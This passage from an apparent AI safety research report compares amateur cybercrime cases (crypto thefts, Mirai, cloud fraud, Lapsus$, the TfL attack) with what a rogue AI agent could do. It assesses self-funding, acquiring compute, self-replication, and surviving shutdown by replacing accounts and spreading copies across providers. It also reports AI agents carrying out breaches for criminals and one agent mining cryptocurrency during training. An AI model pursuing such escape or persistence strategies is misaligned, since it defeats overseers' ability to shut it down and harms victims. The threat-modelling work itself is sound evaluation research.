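All of these sums are small beside what a state can steal. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion in bitcoin and other digital currency within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (ABC News, 2026). *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the FBI put the amount at "more than $6 billion" and held North Korea responsible. The FBI had also blamed the same hackers for a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. No court has tested the attribution to North Korea.

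The Binance theft was about 55 times as large as all the ransoms alleged in Jubair's case, which covers more than three years. It was more than 500 times as large as the thefts in Buchanan's case and more than 50,000 times as large as the Twitter scam. Among the cases that ended in a guilty plea, no documented theft or ransom exceeded about $12 million. The amateur record therefore supports concern about an agent that could steal millions of dollars, but it gives no direct reason to think amateur-level skill is enough to steal billions.

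Thieves can keep less than they steal at this scale too. The FBI asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions connected with the theft, and one specialist in tracing cryptocurrency expected the thieves to spend months trying to make the money usable. Binance lost $6.3 billion, but North Korea may end up with much less.

### Why access did not always pay

Breaking in and collecting payment are separate abilities, but a group that went unpaid may still have been able to collect. Lapsus$ seems to have wanted attention at least as much as money, and it moved on quickly to new victims, so its low income may reflect a lack of interest. An AI agent whose goal was to raise money would not be distracted by a desire for attention. With the same access, it might earn more than Lapsus$ did, or it might find collecting payment harder than breaking in.

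In the other cases, how much the group made depended partly on people outside it. Cryptocurrency firms blocked payments to the Twitter hackers, the jeweller's staff removed the intruders, and PowerSchool could have refused to pay. A dangerous-capability evaluation that ends when an agent gets into a network leaves out these responses, so it can show that the agent matches the access amateurs gained but not whether it would make as much money.

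The court record also can't show how often amateurs fail to collect. Prosecutors are more likely to pursue large losses, and companies have little reason to publicise demands they ignored. The case against Stokes became public because the alleged group had many other victims and the retailer's costs were high. Many smaller failures have probably gone unreported, which would make the typical return on an intrusion lower than these cases suggest.

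But a low return might be enough for an AI agent that only needs to cover its own costs. The Twitter scam took in more than eleven times the $10,000 total budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale. The Board put the cost of starting a low-skill attack at a few thousand dollars, so the scam's takings could have paid for many more attempts. A capability threshold for self-funding would therefore have to be set far below the multimillion-dollar thefts that bring long prison sentences.

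The Twitter hackers had little time to spend the money because the FBI had two suspects in custody 16 days after the takeover, as CNN reported. Police cannot arrest an AI agent, but they can seize its money if they find it, as they did with the $36 million on the server in Jubair's case.

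## Computing power: hijacked devices and defrauded cloud providers

An AI agent with money could, in principle, rent the computers it needs. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the abilities an agent would need to copy itself. One is getting either the money or the computing power to run new copies, and another is installing a copy on a new system.

Money doesn't always buy computing power. By early 2026, rental companies had run out of AI chips to offer at short notice, and existing customers refused to give theirs up even as prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A thief can also take computing power directly, without getting money first. Unlike money, computing power varies in kind as well as amount, and a hijacked computer may be useless for running an AI model.

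Two US cases show how much the kind of computing power matters. In one, three young men took control of a very large number of household devices. In the other, a man in his early forties defrauded two cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet.

### Mirai: hundreds of thousands of weak devices

In the summer and autumn of 2016, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman built a botnet, a collection of computers that someone controls without the owners' knowledge. They were between 18 and 20 years old. Their malicious software, Mirai, spread to wireless cameras, routers and digital video recorders. They used these devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. All three pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the Justice Department.

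The size of the botnet is less certain. The department says "hundreds of thousands" of devices, and FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017) reports over 300,000. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections. That figure may include devices that the three men never controlled, because Jha posted the code on a criminal forum in the autumn of 2016 and other criminals then made their own versions.

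Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that attackers using "novice malicious techniques" had taken over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. The three men looked for known software flaws and previously undisclosed ones, but the Justice Department doesn't say whether they found any of the latter.

The men who used these simple techniques weren't beginners. Jha, who admitted writing the Mirai code, was a former computer science student at Rutgers University, according to SecurityWeek. He had been attacking the university's network since November 2014 and sometimes took its student portal offline for days. His studies also make him a poor example of an amateur without formal training.

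After their arrest, the three men helped the FBI with other cybercrime investigations. In September 2018, a judge sentenced each of them to five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. They also had to keep working with the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*. FCW's *Botnet bandits drop dimes on cybercrimes* (2018) reported that prosecutors praised their "extraordinary assistance and cooperation". The FBI would have had little use for them if they had known only how to infect cameras, so a model that could repeat what Mirai did would not necessarily be as capable as the people who made it.

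### Why a camera can flood a website but not run a large model

A flooding attack needs internet connections and is easy to split among many devices. Each camera sends its traffic independently, so a hundred thousand weak devices add up to a powerful attack. *Testing And Hardening IoT Devices Against the Mirai Botnet* (2020) describes earlier measurements of Mirai's effects on several smart devices. The infection changed their power consumption negligibly in normal use, but their network traffic rose considerably when they joined an attack.

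A large AI model is harder to divide. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the computer has to pass data through the model's layers in order, using billions of weights held in fast memory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), one publicly available model with 122 billion weights runs on two H100s, chips that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, and two smaller models each run on a single A100, an older chip.

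By a rough estimate, hijacked cameras would do the same job badly. At one byte per weight, the larger model takes up about 122 gigabytes. If each camera had 256 megabytes of free memory, holding one copy would take nearly 500 cameras. They would have to work one after another, passing results over home internet connections. If each handover took 20 milliseconds, a single token would take almost ten seconds, before counting computing time. A modest task of 10,000 tokens would take more than a day, and one camera going offline could interrupt it.

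Adding more cameras wouldn't make the model run faster. A botnet of 300,000 could hold several hundred copies, each just as slow. Some newer household devices can run small AI models, but these are much less capable. A botnet like Mirai is close to useless as computing power for the kind of agents that worry safety researchers.

Hijacked devices can still bring in money. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Jha and Norman infected more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used them mainly for advertising fraud, one form of which is generating fake clicks on adverts. SecurityWeek reports earnings of roughly $180,000, which is less than $1.80 per device. It attributes the earnings to all three men, although White did not plead guilty to this second scheme.

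Criminals were still using hijacked devices in much the same way ten years after Mirai. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets totalling more than three million devices. Some of the botnets' attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators allegedly sold access to other criminals, who also used the devices for flooding. In November, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million television boxes, whose operators rented out the owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported.

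The people accused of running such networks are often young. Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa in May over Kimwolf, one of the four botnets, according to KrebsOnSecurity. US prosecutors had earlier charged a 22-year-old with running another flooding service, according to the Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. These accusations are unproven. If true, they are further evidence that one or two young people can control a great many devices, but they don't show whether such people could get hold of AI chips.

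### Parks: cloud computing turned into cryptocurrency

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained computing power closer to what an AI agent would need. Between about January and August 2021, he defrauded two well-known cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing services. He used the services to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Mining means doing large amounts of repetitive calculation in return for new coins.

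Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he had bought with the proceeds. The judge postponed deciding the amount of restitution.

The department doesn't name the providers. Data Center Dynamics' *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports that a company in Seattle lost about $2.5 million and one in Redmond, Washington, lost more than $969,000. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are based in those cities and are the likely victims, but the public accounts of the case don't confirm this.

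Parks is unusual among the people in this record. He was about twice the age of most of the defendants in the other cases, and he seems to have worked alone. He became a customer by deception instead of breaking in, so the skill he needed was persuasion, as it often was for Lapsus$. A test of hacking skill would not detect an AI agent's ability to do what Parks did.

Parks's own account understates the effort the scheme took, so it is a poor measure of his skill. In a 2022 YouTube video, he said he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing a program for mining and then "didn't work the rest of the year". Ten days of one person's time would be close to RAND's lowest tier, OC1, which allows several days. But Parks was promoting himself as an expert on getting rich, which gave him a reason to make the work sound easy, and he also had to deal with the providers' questions while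 the scheme was running.

At least some of the computing power Parks took was suited to AI. The indictment alleges that it included graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek, and AI chips such as the H100 are descended from these. But Parks also mined Monero, a currency designed for mining on ordinary processors, so some of the services may have been no better for running a large model than an office computer. Mining also doesn't require the fast links between machines that the largest models need. Nobody has published a breakdown of what he used.

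The case also shows how much value can be lost when computing power is turned into money. Parks got less than 30 cents in cryptocurrency for each dollar's worth of services, so he came out ahead only because he didn't pay for them. An AI agent that wanted the computing power for itself could avoid this loss, so the theft would be more useful to it than the $1 million Parks mined would suggest.

### What $3.5 million of services would buy

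AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed H100 AI chips at $5.191 an hour each in its US regions in the months before October 2026. At that price, the $3.5 million would buy about 674,000 chip-hours, equal to 77 chips running non-stop for a year, or about 116 over the eight months that the scheme lasted.

The calculation assumes that the $3.5 million reflects the providers' ordinary prices, that all of it could have been spent on H100s and that the chips were never idle. It also mixes prices from different years. Parks could not have used an H100, because Nvidia didn't release it until 2022. The result is the equivalent, in today's AI chips, of the value he took, not an estimate of the chips he had.

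The number of chips depends heavily on the price assumed. SemiAnalysis reports that customers on one-year contracts were paying $2.35 an hour for an H100 in March 2026. At that price, the same sum would buy about 1.49 million chip-hours, or 170 chips for a year. It would buy only 67 chips for a year at $5.97 an hour, the price Amazon charged after an increase in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). A range of roughly 70 to 170 chips is therefore a better estimate than any single number.

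This is tiny compared with a leading AI data centre. The research group Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would have computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) described it as the largest in the world. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic has more electrical power, about 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Seventy-seven chips are about 0.007% of Colossus 2's projected computing power, and the whole site could do 674,000 chip-hours of work in about 37 minutes.

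Training a leading model is therefore far out of reach for someone with the computing power Parks obtained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest training run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s within two years if trends continued. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, so a theft of a fixed size amounts to a shrinking share of what the leading companies have.

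But an agent could keep itself going by running an existing model, which takes far less hardware than training a new one. If the model with 122 billion weights needs two H100s, 77 chips could run 38 copies for a year. Each copy can usually handle several tasks at once, so the number of agents could be considerably higher.

Kinniment and colleagues worried about an AI system with thousands or millions of copies. At Amazon's price before October, a thousand copies of this model would cost about $91 million a year. That is 26 times what Parks took, though less than the ransoms alleged in Jubair's case. The Mirai group's $180,000 from advertising fraud would have rented four H100s for a year, enough for two copies. A capability threshold for computing power therefore depends heavily on whether the developer worries about a few copies surviving or about a very large number of them.

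These figures apply to one publicly available model. An agent based on a leading company's model might need many more chips per copy and would also have to obtain its own weights, which the company guards.

### How the providers noticed

Theft of cloud services is more likely to be noticed than the hijacking of a camera, whose owner may never see a sign of it, because the theft leaves an unpaid bill. The Justice Department says that the providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, and that he deflected their questions. The indictment also alleges that one provider suspended one of his accounts for nonpayment and fraudulent activity, and that he was using a new account within a day. The providers had therefore noticed a problem while the scheme was running, but it isn't clear how soon they first noticed it or how much computing power he used after that.

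The public account also doesn't explain why the scheme ended in August 2021. The providers may have closed Parks's remaining accounts, or he may have stopped. Police arrested him in April 2024, more than two and a half years later. The Justice Department's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) reports that New York's police commissioner credited cooperation between law enforcement and the private sector, which suggests that the providers helped with the investigation.

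Neither provider appears to have said publicly what it changed afterwards, but some of the market has become harder to exploit. AWS charges in advance for the reserved AI chips in the example above, so a customer can't build up a large debt for them. Nothing indicates that it adopted this policy because of Parks. The chip shortage probably contributes too, since a provider with a queue of paying customers has less reason to be generous to an unknown one.

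This makes the Parks case a weak guide to what an AI agent could obtain in 2026. One person got more than $3.5 million of services from two large companies five years earlier, but an agent trying the same thing now might face checks that are anywhere from slightly to much better.

### Why there are so few cases

There is much less evidence on computing power than on money. Mirai is well documented, but the devices it hijacked were unsuited to running large AI models, and Parks was a single offender who wanted cryptocurrency. Neither case involves an amateur who set out to obtain AI chips and run a large model on them. Criminals have stolen access to AI services, which lets them use a model on somebody else's computers but doesn't give them control of the chips. At least one AI agent has mined cryptocurrency during its training, but it already had access to the chips.

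A shortage of cases could mean that AI chips are hard to steal, but it could also mean that few amateurs want them. A teenager can spend stolen money on almost anything, but has to find a use for stolen AI chips before anyone cuts off access. Mining cryptocurrency was an easy use in 2021, but it has become less attractive because Ether, one of the currencies Parks mined, stopped relying on mining in September 2022.

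People have rarely stolen the chips, but an AI agent trying to keep running would have an immediate use for them. The rarity of past thefts is therefore poor evidence of how often such an agent would try to steal them, or how often it would succeed.

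## How long access and groups lasted

Stolen computing power, or money in an account that somebody can freeze, helps an AI agent only for as long as the agent can keep it. A human baseline for persistence therefore has to include how long amateur intruders lasted, which can mean how long they stayed inside one victim's network, kept going after defenders or police found them, or stayed out of custody. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, Thalha Jubair, whom US prosecutors also accuse of many other intrusions, lost his access to Transport for London within four days, but British police didn't arrest him for that intrusion until more than a year later.

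### Staying inside one network

In some of the attacks that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied, the attackers took a "smash-and-grab" approach, putting speed before strategy and sometimes missing the more valuable data. In at least one case they announced that they were inside a company's systems, and the company then cut them off before they had finished copying its data.

The intrusion into Transport for London (TfL) has unusually precise dates. Jubair, then 18, and Owen Flowers, then 17, got in at 5 p.m. on August 31, 2024, according to Graphic Online's *Teen hackers who live streamed cyber-attack on TfL jailed*. They and "others unknown" gained increasingly high levels of access over the next few days, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). On September 3, TfL removed them by cutting off all remote access to its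 systems and disconnecting its computers from the internet.

TfL knew about the intruders for most of that time. It discovered the attack on September 1 after a warning from Britain's National Crime Agency, according to CTV News' *UK court jails young hackers for London transport cyberattack*. The intruders therefore stayed hidden for at most 31 hours and then kept their access for roughly two more days. They kept it even though TfL had rehearsed its response to cyberattacks shortly before the attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*.

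The damage lasted much longer than the access. CTV News reported that some of TfL's services were offline for three months. The National Crime Agency counted 148 systems that stopped working, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. Trains and buses kept running, but passengers had trouble with online payments, discounted travel cards and the booking service for disabled people. TfL's own emergency measures probably caused part of this disruption, so the three months reflect how long the recovery took rather than how long the intruders could keep their access.

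Estimates of the cost differ because they cover different things. The judge put the repairs at about £25 million, excluding protection against future attacks, while the National Crime Agency put losses and recovery costs at £29 million. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that TfL also claimed £10 million in lost income, which probably explains Computer Weekly's total of almost £40 million. The intruders obtained the personal details of about seven million customers, according to CTV News, or as many as ten million, according to Graphic Online.

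Prosecutors also suggested that a shutdown of the transport network could have cost up to £56 billion. The judge called that estimate highly speculative, because the pair neither caused a shutdown nor intended one. A human baseline should use the tens of millions of pounds that the intrusion did cost, because nobody knows whether the pair could have shut down the network.

### Carrying on after discovery

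Arion Kurtaj's case is the clearest example of an amateur who carried on after the police found him. The Court of Appeal's *Arion Kurtaj v R* (2025) gives the dates. Police first arrested him on January 24, 2022, when he was 16 or 17, and took his phones and laptops. The first group of charges, which includes the attack on the chipmaker Nvidia, runs to February, so he kept offending after that arrest. Police arrested him again on March 30 and took a new phone and laptop.

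The court released Kurtaj on bail and banned him from having a smartphone. In September, Lapsus$ broke into the systems of Uber, the financial company Revolut, and Rockstar Games, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* games. Police arrested Kurtaj for the third time on September 22 and found him with an iPhone. Prosecutors said he had been attacking Rockstar moments before officers entered his room.

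Three psychiatrists agreed that Kurtaj had autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the judge found him unfit to plead, so he did not stand trial in the ordinary sense. In August 2023 a jury found that he had done what prosecutors alleged on all twelve counts, including refusing to give police the iPhone's PIN. These findings are not convictions, although The Star's *Jury says UK teens were part of the hacking group* (2023) described them as offences he had committed.

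In December 2023 the judge, Patricia Lees, sent him to a secure hospital with no fixed release date. She said he remained dangerous because of his "skill in gaining unfettered access to computers", according to The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023). A mental health assessment found that he still meant to return to cybercrime as soon as he could, according to AOL's *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order*. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in September 2025 and called the case against him very strong.

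Kurtaj's reoffending also made Lapsus$ look more resilient than it was. Attacks continued after police announced seven arrests in March 2022, and Computer Weekly reported that Kurtaj carried out several of them himself while on bail. Some observers had concluded from the continued attacks that Lapsus$ was a sophisticated, "hydra-like" organisation.

The rest of the Lapsus$ timeline is consistent with a group that depended on a few people. Security researchers first tracked it under that name between September and December 2021, although people had used the name in online forums since June. On March 29, 2022, five days after police announced the seven arrests, the group said on its public channel that it was "back from vacation". It posted its last known public message the next day, the same day police arrested Kurtaj for the second time. In that message, the group directed followers to another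 platform, so the posts may have ended for a reason other than the arrest.

Lapsus$ lasted about a year under that name. The FBI saw no activity from the group after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. The Cyber Safety Review Board found the timing noteworthy but not conclusive, since members could have joined other groups or chosen a new name.

Flowers moved on to new targets even faster than Kurtaj. On September 6, 2024, three days after TfL disconnected its systems, police went to his home and caught him breaking into the networks of two American healthcare providers, SSM Health and Sutter Health. The judge considered these intrusions much less advanced than the one at TfL, and the arrest came before Flowers could do substantial damage. During the TfL attack, he was already on bail in an investigation of ransomware attacks on US companies, which was still open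 when he was sentenced.

### Staying free

The table shows how long each of the three had been offending, and what the police and courts did about it.

| Person | First known offence | Known arrests | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arion Kurtaj | April 2020, aged 15 | January 24, March 30 and September 22, 2022 | Guilty pleas in a youth court, March 2021; hospital order without a time limit, December 2023 |
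| Thalha Jubair | By February 2021, aged 14 | February 2021; September 16, 2025 (TfL) | 18-month youth rehabilitation order, December 2023; guilty plea, June 2026; five and a half years in custody, July 2026 |
| Owen Flowers | August 2024, aged 17 (the first proved in court) | September 6, 2024 and September 16, 2025 (TfL) | Guilty pleas, June 2026; five and a half years in custody, July 2026 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. Kurtaj pleaded guilty to the 2020 offences, but the Court of Appeal ruled that the later jury should not have heard about those pleas, because nobody had assessed whether he was fit to enter them. Flowers's record may start too late, because police formally warned him about hoax calls to the emergency services in October 2023. He refused their offer to help him use his skills legally. Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’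 Ransom Group*, citing unnamed sources, that police arrested Flowers and Jubair in July 2025 over attacks on British retailers, but the National Crime Agency would not confirm the names.

When the City of London Police announced the Lapsus$ sentences in 2023, they could identify Jubair only as a 17-year-old. The Court of Appeal named him in September 2025, after he had become an adult. Without that judgment, the Lapsus$ and TfL cases would look like the work of different people, and Jubair would seem to have started at 18. Other amateurs' careers may look shorter than they were for the same reason.

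All three were known to the police before their best-known intrusions. They were free because courts grant bail, give children community sentences and wait for investigations to finish. Jubair, for example, was about eight months into his 18-month order when he attacked TfL. The time they spent free is therefore poor evidence that they were good at hiding, and an AI agent would not need to match it.

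Computer Weekly reports that officials have admitted the earlier measures did little. The British government has proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which would let courts limit a person's devices and online services based on the risk they pose. Similar conditions have failed before: Kurtaj ignored his smartphone ban, and Flowers broke his bail conditions twice after the TfL arrest, although the National Crime Agency and Infosecurity Magazine disagree about when.

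The arrests came from cooperation between victims, police forces and prosecutors. In the Lapsus$ case, the evidence included seized devices, online chats and servers in the United States. The National Crime Agency said that the TfL convictions would not have been possible if TfL had not contacted the police early. Flowers's laptop contained videos of the attack, and British prosecutors obtained evidence against Jubair from abroad, according to the CPS's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*. (The CPS is the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings criminal cases in England and Wales.)

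How quickly police make an arrest also depends on more than the intruder's ability. Flowers and Jubair took part in the same intrusion, but police arrested Flowers within days and Jubair after a year. Police caught two of the Twitter hackers within weeks, while Charles Parks, who defrauded the cloud providers, stayed free for years.

### Recruits and a shared criminal scene

Groups could outlast their members because they could keep recruiting young people. Krebs reported that many core members of Scattered Spider joined in their early teens after meeting criminals on gaming platforms such as Roblox and Minecraft, and that the group relied on minors for its riskiest work. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that criminal gangs use adolescents in part because the law treats them more leniently than adults. Jubair's lawyers told the court that older criminals had groomed him.

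A faction called Nwgen Team split off from Lapsus$ in mid-2022, when Lapsus$ seemed quiet, and added ransomware to its methods. Jubair went from Lapsus$ to Scattered Spider. Such moves make it hard to say when a group ended, because members can carry on after the group's name disappears, or leave while the name stays in use.

The National Crime Agency says that its action against Flowers and Jubair "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's criminal activity, though it expects other criminals to keep using the name. Microsoft makes a weaker claim, that the arrests materially reduced the group's ability to operate. The agency has an interest in presenting the case as a success, but Microsoft's assessment makes it fairly credible that the group depended heavily on a few people. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks these groups, doubted that the sentences would deter other boys from cybercrime,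 according to Graphic Online.

Hackers who relied on these communities for recruits and help also risked being exposed by them. Krebs reported that in March 2022 the leader of Lapsus$ posted Jubair's real name and phone number in a public chat room. Rival hackers similarly exposed Kurtaj, who had to move to a hotel for his safety.

### How an AI agent would differ

An AI agent cannot be imprisoned, so it could keep working without that interruption, and fear of a sentence would not deter it. Even people can sometimes keep planning attacks from prison. Graphic Online reported that Flowers and Jubair used smuggled phones to discuss further attacks while they awaited trial.

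Seizing hardware, however, could set an agent back much more than it did Kurtaj. Police took his devices twice in just over nine weeks, and he resumed with new ones because he still had his skills. An agent's abilities are stored in its weights, so it could not resume if a cloud provider wiped the only machines that held them. AI chips are also much harder to replace than a phone.

The agent would be safer if it had copies on machines at several companies. A copy is in some ways better than a recruit, because it immediately has all of the original's skills and is unlikely to expose the others over a quarrel. But copies of one model may also behave alike and draw on the same money, which could help investigators who have found one copy find the rest.

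Cutting off an agent could also be much quicker than arresting a person. A cloud provider can close an account without waiting for a trial, an exchange can freeze funds, and a developer can withdraw access to a model if the agent uses it through an ordinary account. The rogue deployments that METR considered plausible would start on AI companies' own computers, where staff who noticed them could switch them off.

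Closing one account may not be enough, however, because the agent might open another, as Parks allegedly did. Stopping an agent spread across several countries would also require the kind of international cooperation that took more than a year to produce Jubair's arrest. Which side has the advantage depends mainly on whether the agent can replace machines and accounts faster than companies can find and close them. The human cases don't show which would be faster, because none of these intruders needed a particular computer to survive.

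Motive also makes the comparison harder. The judge found that "selfish bravado" was the main reason for the TfL attack, and Flowers was broadcasting it to a small audience of other enthusiasts. Lapsus$ sought attention too. Intruders who want an audience have little reason to stay unnoticed for months, so the short duration of their access may reflect what they wanted more than what they could do. An agent trying to keep itself running would probably have different priorities.

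### Many short stays

These groups were able to regain access repeatedly. Krebs reports that three groups of SIM swappers, one of which Jubair allegedly helped to found, broke into the phone company T-Mobile's network more than 100 times in the second half of 2022, or more than once every two days. The count appears to rest on the hackers' own claims, so it may be too high, but even a quarter of it would mean that T-Mobile lost and regained control about once a week.

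The Lapsus$ case shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Evidence before the court showed that the group had taken over more than 900 phone numbers from customers of the British phone companies BT and EE and used them in 29 handsets. Each number gave the group a separate opportunity, probably a brief one, because a customer whose phone stops working has a reason to complain.

None of the cases with known dates shows amateurs hiding inside one organisation for months. The courts and the Cyber Safety Review Board have described repeated short access far more often than long concealment. Longer intrusions may be missing from the record because nobody found them, or because a company found them and did not disclose them.

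These amateur groups rarely stayed unnoticed in one network for weeks, so an agent could fail a dangerous-capability evaluation that requires this and still match the persistence of Lapsus$. A closer test would take away the agent's access or one of its machines partway through, then measure whether it could find a replacement and how long that took.

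## Amateurs who work with AI agents

As far as anyone knows, the intruders in the earlier cases did the work themselves or paid other people to do it. Since 2025, some intruders have handed much of the work to AI agents. Their cases are the best available evidence of what an agent adds when its user has little skill. They also change the human baseline, because an intruder's results no longer show what that person could have done without AI.

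### A beginner with two AI agents

The most detailed account of a beginner is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS. The intruder had put two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a compromised server and was using them to attack other organisations. A friend of the group found the intruder and saved the intruder's files before cleaning the server. Because the agents ran there, the files included logs of more than 1,000 sessions, with the intruder's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. OALABS found evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

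Many of the intruder's instructions were vague, and some only told Claude Code to look into a target. The agent then researched the target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote software to exploit them and collected data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that the intruder seemed unable to provide. The models were at least one generation behind the best available.

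The researchers found nothing in the logs to confirm that he made money by selling data or stealing funds. The agent wrote a report on each successful breach, estimating the data's value in dollars, and in one session it ranked the victims by projected value. These estimates, like an unpaid ransom demand, are weak evidence of earnings. He might have made money somewhere the logs did not cover, but the older gap between gaining access and earning income from it seems to persist even with agents.

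The intruder also exposed his identity. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether somebody had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, though no court has tested this. An agent that can breach a company does not necessarily make its user careful. An agent acting on its own behalf would have no such personal details to reveal, but it could still leave logs on somebody else's server.

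### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic sees more cases than outside researchers do, because it can investigate how people use Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, but Anthropic did not report that anyone paid.

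This criminal was probably not a beginner, because the agent worked from a file that described the criminal's preferred methods in some detail. Anthropic called the file only a guide and said the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the threats. The agent also studied victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. But Anthropic published simulated examples instead of the real file and sessions, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the strategy came from the criminal.

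In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used AI agents against about thirty targets and got into a few of them. Ten months later, it said every class of attacker it had investigated now worked this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its cases range from Russian espionage to a lone political activist.

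Some of the largest thefts involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Transport for London discovered its intruders within 31 hours, which would have been far too slow to stop that intrusion. If an agent can finish a theft within hours, long-term access matters less for stealing data, although it still matters for an agent that needs computers to run on.

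The activist, a French speaker, targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had breached at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The activist also combined the stolen records with tens of millions of entries from older breaches to build a search site for exposing people connected to a political movement.

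At least four of the activist's break-ins used a previously undocumented software flaw. Lapsus$ is not known to have used such a flaw, so one person with an agent did something the group apparently had not. Anthropic says Claude helped develop the attack but does not say how capable the activist was beforehand.

### Whether sophistication still identifies an attacker

Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Custom tools and dozens of simultaneous victims used to suggest a state or a well-funded gang, but Anthropic argues that a lone individual can now build such tools and attack that many victims at once.

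One of its cases partly supports this. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and ran an automated search for software flaws that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. They therefore had the kind of training that small amateur groups lack.

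Sophistication was already not a very reliable signal before AI agents, since some observers had overrated Lapsus$. Anthropic has better evidence for the narrower claim that investigators can no longer infer how many people took part in an intrusion from the amount of custom software or the number of victims.

Unsolved cases are harder to use in a baseline, because an investigator who assumes that a state was behind an impressive intrusion will leave it out of the amateur record, even if one person and an agent carried it out.

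### Stolen access to AI services

Several of these attackers did not pay for the AI they used. Software companies that build on a commercial model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. A criminal who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic lists three benefits of a stolen key: it has resale value, it provides computing power, and it makes the criminal's activity appear to come from the key's owner.

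ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The intruder in the OALABS case stole a working copy of Claude Code and its session history from a software developer in February 2026. His files included other stolen copies. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Cisco researchers also saw attackers who appeared to be using companies' AI accounts.

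Some criminals now target AI companies for this reason. A Russian-speaking attacker who had already stolen one AI vendor's keys went after about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys came from its customers and that the attacker never got into its own systems.

Stolen keys increase the computing power an amateur can obtain, because the thief can use a leading model without having the chips or the weights. An AI agent built on a commercial model could in principle benefit in the same way. But it could easily lose access, because the customer or the developer can cancel the key, and the developer can examine what the agent has been doing. The periods in Anthropic's cases, three weeks and a month, were much shorter than the roughly eight months during which Charles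 Parks obtained cloud services by fraud.

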